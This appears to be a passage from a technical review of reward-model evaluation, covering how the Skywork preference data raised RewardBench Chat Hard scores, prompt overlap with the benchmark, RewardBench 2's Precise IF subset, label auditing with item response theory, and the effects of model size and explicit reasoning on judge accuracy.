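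The biggest improvement came from training data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the same two language models on three sets of preference pairs. The models' Chat Hard scores were as follows.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K, a mixture of eight older datasets | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| The Skywork sources before filtering, 378,000 pairs | 84.5 | 87.5 |
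| The filtered Skywork set, about 80,000 pairs | 87.3 | 91.4 |

Changing the data added 20 points for both models. Most of that came from the choice of sources, and filtering added another 3 or 4 points. By comparison, Chat Hard accuracy stayed between 87.3% and 91.8% when Liu and colleagues tried eight versions of the loss function on the larger model. Accuracy on the easy Chat section fell slightly with the new data, from 98.0% to 95.8% for the smaller model.

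About 73% of the filtered set comes from Magpie, a family of datasets written by language models. Its builders give a chat model the opening of an empty conversation, and the model writes a plausible user request and then five responses to it. ArmoRM scores the responses, and the highest and lowest become the chosen and rejected pair. Liu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 30% of the maths and coding pairs and 10% of the rest. The leading reward model of late 2024 was therefore trained mostly on preferences set by ArmoRM, the leader in mid-2024. The remaining data comes from HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, a safety dataset called WildGuardMix, and OffsetBias.

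OffsetBias is the source most directly relevant to Chat Hard. For its 8,504 pairs, about a tenth of the total, strong models wrote the rejected responses to look well formed but contain a specific error. LLMBar's adversarial subsets use much the same idea. An earlier reward model named after the dataset, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, had already reached 81.8% on Chat Hard. The Skywork comparison changes all the sources at once, so it doesn't isolate what these pairs contributed.

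Training reward models on polished wrong answers changes what Chat Hard measures, though it is a reasonable way to teach them to reject such answers. The adversarial pairs were unfamiliar to the reward models of 2023. OffsetBias contains thousands of similar pairs, so the Chat Hard score of a model trained on it is weaker evidence of how that model would handle a new kind of misleading answer.

The second Skywork generation scaled this up. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public preference pairs and cleaned them in two stages:

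1. People checked the labels on a seed set, with the help of search engines and language models. The researchers tested a reward model on the checked pairs, looked for new pairs resembling the ones it got wrong, and had language models label those, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.
2. Reward models and language models then filtered the rest without further human checks, which brought the total to 26 million pairs.

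The 40M version also trains on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. In a single-round test, human checking raised the average score across several benchmarks by 2.3 points, while labelling by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

### Overlap between the training data and the test

In autumn 2024 Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, found that the first Skywork dataset shared prompts with the benchmark. A script searched both sets of prompts for shared runs of at least seven words. It matched 673 RewardBench prompts, according to his note *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

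Nobody seems to have copied the RewardBench prompts on purpose. The matches that Lambert first traced came from Magpie Ultra, whose prompts Llama 3.1 405B had generated from an empty conversation. Lambert guesses that Meta had trained the model on some of the RewardBench prompts, so it reproduced them. This is quite likely for the Chat Hard prompts, because LLMBar had taken instructions from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

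Most of the overlap lies elsewhere, with 530 of the 673 matches in the maths and coding subsets. Chat Hard has 41:

| Chat Hard subset | Matched prompts | Pairs in subset |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 5 | 37 |
| Natural | 5 | 100 |
| Neighbor | 12 | 134 |
| GPTInst | 12 | 92 |
| GPTOut | 2 | 47 |
| Manual | 5 | 46 |

The 41 matched pairs are too few to explain the rise. Even if Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B got all of them right only because of the overlap, it would still score 90.6% (376 of 415) without them. Also, only the prompts matched. The Magpie pairs had their own responses, so the training data did not indicate which LLMBar response was correct.

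Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both models. On Chat Hard, the smaller model rose from 87.3% to 88.4% and the larger fell from 91.4% to 89.9%, changes of about five and seven pairs, which are well within the noise. The overall averages rose slightly. The cleaned set still shared wording with 460 benchmark prompts, but the results were virtually identical when the team removed every remaining match.

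Preference 700K is perhaps the best evidence that leaked prompts alone don't explain high Chat Hard scores. It matched 800 RewardBench prompts, more than the Skywork set did, but the models trained on it scored only 67% and 72% on Chat Hard.

For the second generation, the evidence is harder to judge because the team has not released the data. Liu and colleagues removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. In a stricter check, they searched prompts and responses for shared runs of as few as five words, had a language model discard coincidental matches, and found no real contamination. But Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that word matching misses paraphrases. Wang, HelpSteer2's lead author, also found it suspicious that one small classifier beat every earlier reward model on seven quite different benchmarks.

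Wang then looked for signs of overfitting on JudgeBench, a test of judges on difficult questions. In its knowledge subset of 154 pairs, prompts end by asking for the answer letter to be repeated five times. Wang removed that request and the repeated letters, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The 40M model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. Those four included the standard V2 model, so the result is more a warning about the 40M version than about the whole series. The experiment covered only JudgeBench, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent one on Chat Hard.

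### Fitted to the benchmark or better at the task

A model can also overfit to a benchmark without being trained on any of its prompts. Developers try several datasets and settings and publish what scores well, and others then build on the best-scoring model. By July 2025, according to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Their high scores are therefore not independent signs of progress. The Skywork team had reached averages as high as 96.8% by late 2024 with further filtering, but held those models back partly because it was unclear whether the gains came from overfitting.

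Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. Among models they had trained themselves, those that did well on one version generally did well on the other. The correlation was weaker among outside models, which they read as a possible sign of "metric capture to version 1". Leading models also scored 20 or more points lower on the second version, but that drop alone is weak evidence of metric capture because the second version has harder subjects and usually four responses to choose from.

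The looser link is not very strong evidence either. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the two versions for 17 of their own models (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Three of the 17 were deliberately bad models trained on reversed labels, and such extreme cases raise a correlation; without them it is about 0.90. The correlation is nearly the same, about 0.87, for the 24 earlier classifiers that Liu and colleagues list in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. However, the groups are small, and these 24 are not the same outside models that Malik and colleagues plotted.

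High scores on Chat Hard did not reliably carry over to other benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on Chat Hard, against 89.9% for the Skywork 27B model retrained on cleaned data, but GPT-4o did better on four of the six other benchmarks in the V2 paper. One of the four was RM-Bench, which has a hard level where the correct response is plain and the wrong one has the more attractive style. The 27B model scored 42.1% on that level, below the 50% expected from guessing. ArmoRM scored 55.8%, about 14 points higher, though it had scored 13 points lower than the 27B model on Chat Hard. RM-Bench tests mostly factual and technical correctness, not instruction following, but the weakness looks like the one LLMBar exposed in 2023, and it evidently persisted in models that did very well on LLMBar's own pairs.

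There is also good evidence that part of the improvement is real. Malik and colleagues built the Focus section of RewardBench 2 using LLMBar's method with new prompts. They took requests from real users, most of them previously unpublished, and had a language model alter each one slightly. Responses to the altered requests became the wrong answers to the originals. For example, one original request was for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response describes the bomb's environmental effects. Each item has four responses, so random guessing would score 25%.

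The two original Skywork models scored 96.2% and 93.2% on Focus. Malik and colleagues also ran a cleaner test by training the same starting models on different data. A reward model based on Tulu 8B scored 71.3% when trained on a general preference mixture called Tulu and 93.7% when trained on the Skywork data. One based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2% and 92.3%, respectively. The models therefore learned something from the Skywork data that carries over to new prompts, which they could not have done by memorising LLMBar.

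The skill that carries over is probably noticing when a response answers a slightly different question. Unlike Neighbor, Focus doesn't deliberately make the wrong answers better written, so a high score on Focus doesn't show that reward models no longer favor polished writing. Together with the RM-Bench result, this suggests that the reward models of late 2024 had become much better at spotting off-topic answers, but that style could still mislead them when both answers were on topic.

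The V2 models seem to have improved on both counts. The standard Llama-based version scored 98.4% on Focus and 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard level. The 40M version scored 93.5% on the hard level, though Wang's test calls for more caution about its scores. RM-Bench had been public since October 2024, so the doubts about unreleased training data apply to the RM-Bench scores too. They apply less to the Focus result because most of the prompts were new in June 2025.

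### The leaderboard since 2025

By July 2025 the first RewardBench leaderboard listed 166 reward models, and its scores no longer separated the best ones well. Near 90% accuracy, the margin of error on Chat Hard is about plus or minus 3 points, and some of the remaining errors may also reflect the few debatable labels in LLMBar. Liu and colleagues found that models scoring above 90% on RewardBench as a whole did not reliably do better on newer benchmarks than models scoring about 80%. A low score on Chat Hard's LLMBar pairs still suggests a weak model, but a high score is now a minimum requirement.

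Contamination will also become harder to rule out over time. *RewardBench*'s pairs are public, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that even a benchmark that is clean at release can later enter training data. Ai2 responded to the Skywork overlap by flagging models known to have trained on that dataset. Wang objects that flagging gives developers a reason to hide their training data, and proposes labelling every model by how open its training data is and using benchmarks with private test data.

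Ai2 has shifted its focus to RewardBench 2, but the original leaderboard was still running in March 2026 on Ai2's *Reward Bench* page, with a separate collection for the second version. In September 2025, the latest model in the file history of Ai2's *reward-bench*, the leaderboard's code, was PGRM, a Databricks reward model added about four weeks earlier.

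## 2025: RewardBench 2 and precise instructions

Most of Chat Hard tests whether a scorer can detect that a response answers the wrong question. RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, kept a similar test, called Focus, and added Precise IF, in which all four responses address the question but only one follows a small, exact rule. Several reward models with near-perfect scores on Focus got most of the Precise IF items wrong.

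### The six subsets

The first version of RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, most of them previously unreleased, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. Malik and colleagues divided the items into six subsets and used a different method for each.

| Subset | Items | How the builders separated right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
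| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate |
| Precise IF | 160 | A program checked each response against the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules about when to refuse, followed by checks by hand |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer an altered version of the prompt |
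| Ties | 102 | The builders wrote questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow |

Outside the Ties subset, every item has one correct response and three wrong ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so Precise IF counts for a sixth of it despite having only 9% of the items. Even so, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a classifier, came second overall in June 2025 with 76.7%, despite scoring 37.2% on Precise IF. It averaged 84.6% on the other five subsets.

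### How a Precise IF item is made

Each prompt came from a real user and has an added constraint from the list behind IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark that the paper's first version calls IFEval-OOD. The pairings were checked by hand, since some constraints only suit certain prompts. A rule about naming variables, for instance, only makes sense in a request for code. Five strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the responses. A short program called a verifier function tested whether each response met the constraint, and each item has one response that passed and three that failed.

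An emoji constraint shows what the scorer has to do. Suppose a user asks how to keep basil fresh, and the added constraint is to end every sentence with an emoji. One model writes four responses, all with the same sensible advice:

- The first ends each of its five sentences with an emoji.
- The second does so until the last sentence, which ends with a full stop.
- The third puts the emojis at the start of the sentences.
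- The fourth has a single emoji at the very end.

The program splits each response into sentences and checks how each one ends, so only the first response passes. All four are helpful, cheerful and full of advice about basil, so a scorer that judges by general impression can barely tell them apart. The scorer has to check every sentence, because noticing that a response contains emojis isn't enough.

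All four responses come from the same model because the task has two goals, answering the question and meeting the constraint, and Malik and colleagues saw no obvious way to rank them. A scorer could reasonably prefer an excellent answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the required emojis to a poor answer from a much weaker model that included them. Responses from one model are usually of similar quality, so the main difference is whether they meet the constraint. Malik and colleagues also dropped constraints that spoiled the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

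Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. A reward model based on Llama might therefore prefer a Llama response whether or not it met the constraint. Using the same model to write all four responses to an item also removes this possible distortion.

Because of this design, a scorer that ignored the instruction should score near chance (25%) on Precise IF, or slightly lower if obeying the constraint makes a response a little more awkward. On LLMBar, the same scorer could fall far below chance. QRM-Gemma's 37.2% on Precise IF therefore suggests that it detects a few violations, misses most of them, and has no strong preference for the wrong answers.

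### Scores from 33% to 66%

The first version of the paper reports that leading models score "below 40%" on Precise IF. The current version, which Malik and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports several scores well above that.

| Scorer | Type | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 61.9 |
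| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted judge | 54.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | judge trained to grade against short written tests | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted judge | 41.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | classifier | 37.2 |

Timing is part of the explanation. Skywork released its V2 models in July 2025, a month after the paper's first version. The Gemini 2.5 Pro score in that version, 46.9%, came from a May preview of the model and is 15 points below the later figure.

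But the statement was imprecise even in June, when 14 of the 25 scorers in the first version's main results were above 40% and the best, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 55.3%. "Below 40%" is best read as a description of the leading classifiers of 2024, because the sentence directly before it is about models that led the original RewardBench. It roughly fits those models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the leader in September 2024, scored 40.3% on Precise IF, and the version retrained on cleaned data scored 37.5%.

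With 160 items, the margin of error on each score is 7 or 8 points. The seven-item gap between Skywork V2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be luck. The 20-item gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 is harder to attribute to luck, and it shows that a later release isn't always a better judge of constraints. GPT-4o scored 33.1%, barely above the range expected from guessing.

### Noticing the wrong topic and checking a rule

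Focus, which follows LLMBar's method, is easy to compare with Precise IF because both use four responses. The scores below are from the June 2025 version.

| Scorer | Focus | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 45.0 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7 | 55.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 76.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 39.7 |

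QRM-Gemma picks the on-topic response almost every time on Focus, but on Precise IF it picks the response that follows the rule only a little more than a third of the time. GPT-4.1 scores 22 points lower on Focus and slightly higher on Precise IF. Across all 25 scorers, the correlation between Focus and Precise IF scores is only about 0.24. This probably understates the link somewhat, because the list contains only high-scoring models and the Precise IF scores are noisy.

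The comparison of training data by Malik and colleagues gives cleaner evidence. Across five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, switching from the Tulu data to the Skywork data raised the best run's Focus score by 15 points on average. It raised Precise IF by only 1 point, with changes ranging from a loss of 7 to a gain of 6. So the data that taught reward models to reject off-topic answers taught them almost nothing about checking constraints. (Larger starting models are a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

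An off-topic answer usually differs from a good one throughout, in both vocabulary and subject, so a general impression of the text is enough to reject it. Breaking a precise instruction, such as by omitting an emoji or including a forbidden letter u, may affect only one character in a page. A classifier must also score the response in a single pass and can't check it sentence by sentence. This may be why judges took the top three places on Precise IF in June 2025, although other judges did worse than many classifiers.

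For the same reason, the rise in Chat Hard scores during 2024 is weak evidence that reward models improved at judging whether responses follow precise instructions. The reward models of late 2024 could handle LLMBar's pairs, but they still failed most of the time when the criterion was a specific detail.

### Comparing four responses with two

A score of 40% on Precise IF looks worse than GPT-4's 73% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs partly because the scorer must rate the correct response above three wrong ones on Precise IF, but only one on LLMBar. Converting a score from one format to the other requires an assumption about how scores vary.

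The usual choice is the equal-variance Gaussian model, which psychologists use for tests where people pick one option out of several. It assumes that all scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean d for correct responses and mean 0 for wrong ones. d measures how well the scorer separates correct responses from wrong ones.

With two responses, the scorer is right when the correct response's score is higher. The difference between the scores has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

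P₂ = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With four responses, the correct one must beat three rivals. If its score is x, each rival falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all three do with probability Φ(x)³. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

P₄ = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)³ dx,

where φ is the standard normal density. The conversion then takes two steps:

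1. Set P₄ to 0.40 and solve numerically, which gives d ≈ 0.52.
2. Put that value into the first formula: P₂ = Φ(0.52/1.414) = Φ(0.37) ≈ 0.64.

So 40% with four responses is equivalent to about 64% with two. The same calculation converts QRM-Gemma's 37.2% on Precise IF to 62% and its 95.4% on Focus to 98%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54.4% becomes 75%, and Skywork V2's 66.3% becomes 83%.

The result changes if we assume instead that a scorer either identifies the correct response with certainty or guesses at random among all of them. To reach 40% with four responses, it must identify the answer on 20% of items and guess correctly on a quarter of the rest (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40). With two responses, the same scorer would reach 60% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60).

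If the scorer ranks responses consistently, its score also sets limits on its pairwise accuracy without any statistical model. With four responses per item, an item the scorer gets right contains three correct comparisons, since the correct response beat every rival, and an item it gets wrong contains at most two. A score of 40% therefore implies an average accuracy on those comparisons of between 40% and 0.40 + 0.60 × 2/3 = 80%. The Gaussian figure of 64% is a reasonable estimate within that wide range.

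Even after conversion, the scores come from tests of different difficulty. The older test most similar to Precise IF is LLMBar's extra set of 89 constraint pairs, on which GPT-4 scored 47% with general rules in its prompt. GPT-4o's 33.1% on Precise IF converts to about 58%. The higher score doesn't clearly show that GPT-4o was better at checking constraints, because the wrong response in the LLMBar pairs is the better written one, which isn't the case in Precise IF.

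*RM-OPD* (2026), a study of judges that compare two responses at a time, bridges the formats in another way by splitting each maths and safety item in RewardBench 2 into three comparisons. A judge gets credit only if it picks the correct response in all three. This is the same as ranking the correct response first for a reward model with one fixed score per response, but it is a stricter test for a judge. A judge that guesses separately on each comparison succeeds 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time, half the usual chance level of 25%.

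### Ranking four responses or rating each one

A classifier gives each response a score, and the response with the highest score wins. A prompted judge has no such score, so Malik and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt.

The ranking prompt contains the user's request and all four responses, and the judge picks the best. The rating prompt contains only one of the responses, which the judge rates from 1 to 10. After four separate calls, the highest-rated response wins. Rating is closer than ranking to what a reward model does and to how many training methods use one.

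Ratings often tie, and the partial credit shrinks as more responses tie, to a quarter of a point when all four do. This is the average result of breaking the tie at random, so a judge that gives every response a 9 scores 25%, the chance level.

In the basil example, a judge that rates each response separately might well give all four a 9, because each is a good answer with emojis. A judge that sees all four together can more easily notice differences in where the emojis are placed. However, the order of the responses can sway a judge that ranks them. *VERA* (2026) therefore shows judges the four responses in four rotated orders and averages the results, so a judge that always picks the first position gets 25%.

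Malik and colleagues reported each model's score with whichever prompt worked better for it. This is generous to the judges, but two judges' scores may come from different tasks, so some of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 could be due to the prompt.

Some of the published percentages reflect partial credit for ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 55.3% equals 88.5 points out of 160, and QRM-Gemma's 37.2% equals 59.5 points. Half points are impossible without partial credit, so even a classifier like QRM-Gemma occasionally gives two responses the same score. Ties are rare overall, with fractional credits making up about 2% of the entries in item-level results for 188 models on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. The rate may be much higher among judges that rate on a ten-point scale.

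### Doubtful labels

A program can give a questionable verdict even though it applies the same rule to every response and so avoids disagreements about taste. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched several benchmarks for wrong labels by looking at how 114 models answered. Sander Land also co-wrote RewardBench 2.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the probability that a model agrees with an item's label is

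P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how steeply agreement changes with ability. The floor c is the agreement expected from very weak models, and the ceiling d (unrelated to the d in the Gaussian model) is the agreement expected from extremely strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the fit with d = 0 is better, agreement with the label falls as models get stronger, which suggests that the label may be wrong.

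The method flagged 23 of the 112 Precise IF items it covered, or 21%. In every other subset of RewardBench 2, it flagged 10% or less. Land and Bikel reviewed the most strongly flagged items by hand, including eight from Precise IF. The usual problem was that the response labelled correct followed the constraint literally, while a rejected one better served the constraint's purpose. In the basil example, a long run-on sentence ending in an emoji would pass the program's check but would be unlikely to satisfy the user.

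The 21% is not an error rate, because not every flagged item is mislabelled. Across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of flagged items to be mislabelled or debatable, but it may share other models' blind spots. The method also assumes that stronger models are more likely to be right. Land and Bikel acknowledge that it fails when strong models agree on the same plausible wrong answer. That could happen often on a test of exact constraints, where the method will flag a correct label if most strong judges miss the same stray letter.

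Wrong labels would lower even a flawless judge's score, to 79% if all 23 flagged labels were wrong or to 93% if only the eight strongly flagged ones were. The best results of 2025 may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than 66% suggests.

The suspect labels also cast doubt on the top result. On flagged items from all the preference benchmarks, Skywork's V2 Llama 8B model agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. If the same rates held on Precise IF, the extra agreement would have added about 0.21 × (78 − 38) = 8 points to the model's score, which would otherwise be about 58% instead of 66.3%. Land and Bikel suggest two explanations, accidental contamination and fitting too closely to the benchmarks, but can't tell which is right because Skywork has not released the V2 training data. The model may also reward literal compliance, as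 the verifier programs do. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore weak evidence that it checks constraints better.

### Scores for newer models

Few published Precise IF scores cover models released in 2026. *VERA*, from October 2026, reports results on the subset, but its judges are Qwen3 models from 2025 with further training. In June, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, and two small Qwen3 models from 2025, each with three kinds of prompt:

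- a plain request to pick the best response
- the same request with a list of criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for the particular prompt
- the same request with an "evaluation skill", a reusable document that explains how to judge this type of item

| Judge | Plain | With written criteria | With evaluation skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 56.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 41.1 | 42.8 |
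| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 34.4 | 40.6 |

Only the first column shows the judges' off-the-shelf performance, and progress there is unimpressive. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a year earlier, and both Qwen3 models scored within the range expected from guessing. The comparison is rough because Yue and colleagues used 100 of the 160 items to develop the skill and tested on the other 60, which leaves a margin of error of about 12 points.

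The jump from 45.0% to 76.1% is too large to be luck. Since only the prompt changed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash could evidently check many constraints that it overlooked or underweighted when asked only for the best response. To build the skill, a language model analyzed judgments on the 100 development items along with the correct answers, drafted several procedures, and kept the one that worked best on those items. A skill built this way can include general instructions, such as putting constraints first, but it can also include rules that fit this benchmark in particular, such as favoring literal compliance. Some of the gain may therefore not carry over to other tests of constraints.

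Written criteria avoid that problem because DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them from the prompt alone. They raised all three judges' Precise IF scores by 8 to 12 points, which is suggestive, though each judge's gain is within the noise. They did not help on every subset. Qwen3-8B's safety score fell by 16 points, which left its average over five subsets unchanged at 57.0%. Stating a criterion seems to help when the better response is better because it meets that criterion.

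As of December 2026, there appear to be no published Precise IF scores for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some results for other recent models could be worked out from the individual answers Land and Bikel released for their 114 models, which date from 2023 to 2026 and include GPT-5.4.

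## 2024–2026: what larger models and explicit reasoning added

Besides changing the training data or the prompt, developers can use a larger model or have a judge reason at length before giving its verdict. With the training recipe held fixed, larger reward models improved little on Chat Hard and, in the best-controlled comparison, showed no measurable gain on Precise IF. Reasoning helped much more, at least on Chat Hard, where it raised one small judge's score by 19 points with less than twice the compute.

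### Size on Chat Hard

Leaderboard comparisons rarely isolate the effect of size, because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too. Starling-RM-34B scored 11 points higher on Chat Hard than Starling-RM-7B, but its developers also started from a different language model, Yi 34B. The table lists model families whose members differ mainly in size, all tested by Lambert and colleagues.

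| Family | Type | Billions of parameters | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 | DPO | 7, 13, 70 | 56.1, 58.3, 60.5 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat | DPO | 0.5, 1.8, 4, 7, 14, 72 | 62.9, 60.3, 62.7, 69.1, 70.2, 66.0 |
| Archangel, built on Llama | DPO | 7, 13, 30 | 44.5, 43.0, 44.7 |
| Archangel, built on Pythia | DPO | 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 37.3, 33.6, 34.2, 36.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | prompted judge | 8, 70 | 41.6, 58.9 |

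Lambert and colleagues conclude that larger DPO reward models are clearly better, but the evidence on Chat Hard is thin. Tulu 2 gained 4.4 points between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which is 20 more pairs out of 456. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.5 points. Nineteen of those 20 pairs were in the adversarial subsets, where even the largest model got only 56% right. On GPTInst it got 35%, still well below chance. The Archangel models, from the company Contextual AI, didn't improve with size. Starting from Llama instead of Pythia made more difference to them than a tenfold increase in parameters.

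A tendency to choose plainer answers may have inflated the Qwen1.5 14B model's score, and this tendency was even stronger in the family's smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. The smallest model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. On the adversarial pairs, it got 212 of 319 right, one more than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. But it also chose the weak Alpaca model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's in 91 of 100 easy pairs, while the largest Qwen model chose GPT-4 Turbo's answer in 73 of them. The larger Qwen models were evidently better at recognizing what a good answer usually looks like, which helps on ordinary pairs and can hurt on adversarial ones.

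Prompted judges gained more. The larger Llama 3 Instruct model scored 17 points higher than the smaller one, and on the adversarial pairs alone the score rose from about 30% to 49%. The smaller model therefore chose the wrong answer more often than not on those pairs, and the larger one was still no better than guessing. Claude 3 scores rose similarly, from 52.0% for Haiku to 56.6% for Sonnet and 60.3% for Opus, though Anthropic has not disclosed the models' sizes.

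One possible reason is that a prompted judge depends on its general ability to understand a request, which grows with size. A reward model learns its preferences from training pairs, and small and large models may learn much the same preferences from the same pairs. Results for Prometheus 2, a judge fine-tuned for grading, fit this explanation. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 49.1% and its much larger mixture-of-experts version scored 47.1%.

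### Size on Precise IF

Malik and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison on Precise IF. They trained classifiers from the 8B- and 70B-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3, using the same preference data for both sizes. Each cell below gives the 8B score, then the 70B score.

| Subset | Llama, combined data | Tulu, combined data | Tulu, Tulu data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise IF | 44.4 → 41.9 | 38.8 → 36.9 | 35.6 → 32.5 |
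| Focus | 90.7 → 86.5 | 88.9 → 77.8 | 71.3 → 63.2 |
| Safety | 89.6 → 88.4 | 89.8 → 86.9 | 81.1 → 83.1 |
| Factuality | 74.3 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 80.8 | 74.3 → 79.6 |
| Math | 61.7 → 69.9 | 57.9 → 67.8 | 62.3 → 65.6 |
| Ties | 76.4 → 88.3 | 60.6 → 83.1 | 56.1 → 73.1 |
| Average | 72.8 → 76.1 | 68.2 → 72.2 | 63.5 → 66.2 |

Malik and colleagues observe that larger reward models do better on the benchmark, which holds for the average score. The average rose because of gains in factuality, maths and ties, where knowing more helps. In all three comparisons, scores fell on both subsets that test whether a response does what the prompt asks.

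The drops on Precise IF are three, four and five items out of 160. Each difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so these drops don't show that larger models are worse, and they don't rule out a modest true gain. On Focus, the drops are too large to be chance, but training settings may explain them. Malik and colleagues tried many settings on the 8B models, and the table lists the best run for each. They trained only a few 70B models, using the settings that had worked best at 8B.

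The type of language model a classifier is built on seems to matter more than its size. With the combined data, a classifier built on the pretrained Llama 8B scored 36.2% on Precise IF, and one built on the Instruct version scored 44.4%. Classifiers built on the same two versions of Qwen 7B got identical scores. Instruct models have already been trained to follow instructions, and Malik and colleagues think such skills carry over to the reward model.

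One apparent counterexample is in the second Skywork generation, where the version built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 45.6% on Precise IF and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3%. The Llama 8B model's judgments matched doubtful labels suspiciously often, so part of its lead may not be real. In the same generation, moving from Qwen3 4B to Qwen3 8B raised the score only from 46.3% to 50.0%, a difference of six items.

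Size did help these models resist attractive style. On RM-Bench's hard level, Liu and colleagues report scores of 54.8% for the Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters, 67.9% for the one with 4 billion and 70.1% for the one with 8 billion. On the easy level, all three scored between 90% and 92%. A larger model trained on good data can therefore be less easily misled by style, even if it isn't much better at checking a precise rule.

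### Reasoning switched off and on

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is difficult for the same reason as comparing models of different sizes, because the two usually differ in training as well. Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, largely avoids this problem. Each model has a switch that selects whether it answers directly or writes out a long chain of reasoning first, and both modes use the same weights.

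In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models as judges, with and without reasoning. They showed every pair in both orders and kept the prompt the same. They also tried to improve the non-reasoning judges with methods that were more familiar or took less compute than reasoning. The table gives accuracy on Chat Hard, and the compute each method needed on the 4B model relative to a plain verdict.

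| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Compute (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 44.5 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 1.0× |
| Three verdicts combined | 46.1 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 3.0× |
| Written rubric | 44.7 | 49.7 | 68.9 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.8 | 49.6 | 70.3 | 1.5× |
| Seven worked examples | 48.4 | 52.1 | 69.4 | 7.2× |
| Reasoning on | 46.6 | 60.1 | 78.8 | 1.9× |

Reasoning added 2 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 14 at 1.7 billion and 19 at 4 billion. The 4B judge scored 78.8%, so it got at least 70% of the adversarial pairs right, even if it made no mistakes on the ordinary ones. That is close to GPT-4's result in 2023 with the plain prompt, and the 4B model is small enough to run on a laptop.

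The smallest judge scored below 50% in both modes, although 46.6% is within the range expected from guessing. Reasoning did help it on the easy Chat section, where its score rose from 64% to 83%. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of ability before reasoning can help with difficult comparisons.

Combining three verdicts tripled the compute and barely helped. Voting averages out random errors, but it can't correct a judge that reliably prefers the same wrong answer. Written rubrics helped more and added the least compute of any aid, but Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate one for each subset of RewardBench. A rubric written for the Neighbor pairs can describe the trick those pairs use, which a rubric for ordinary use couldn't do.

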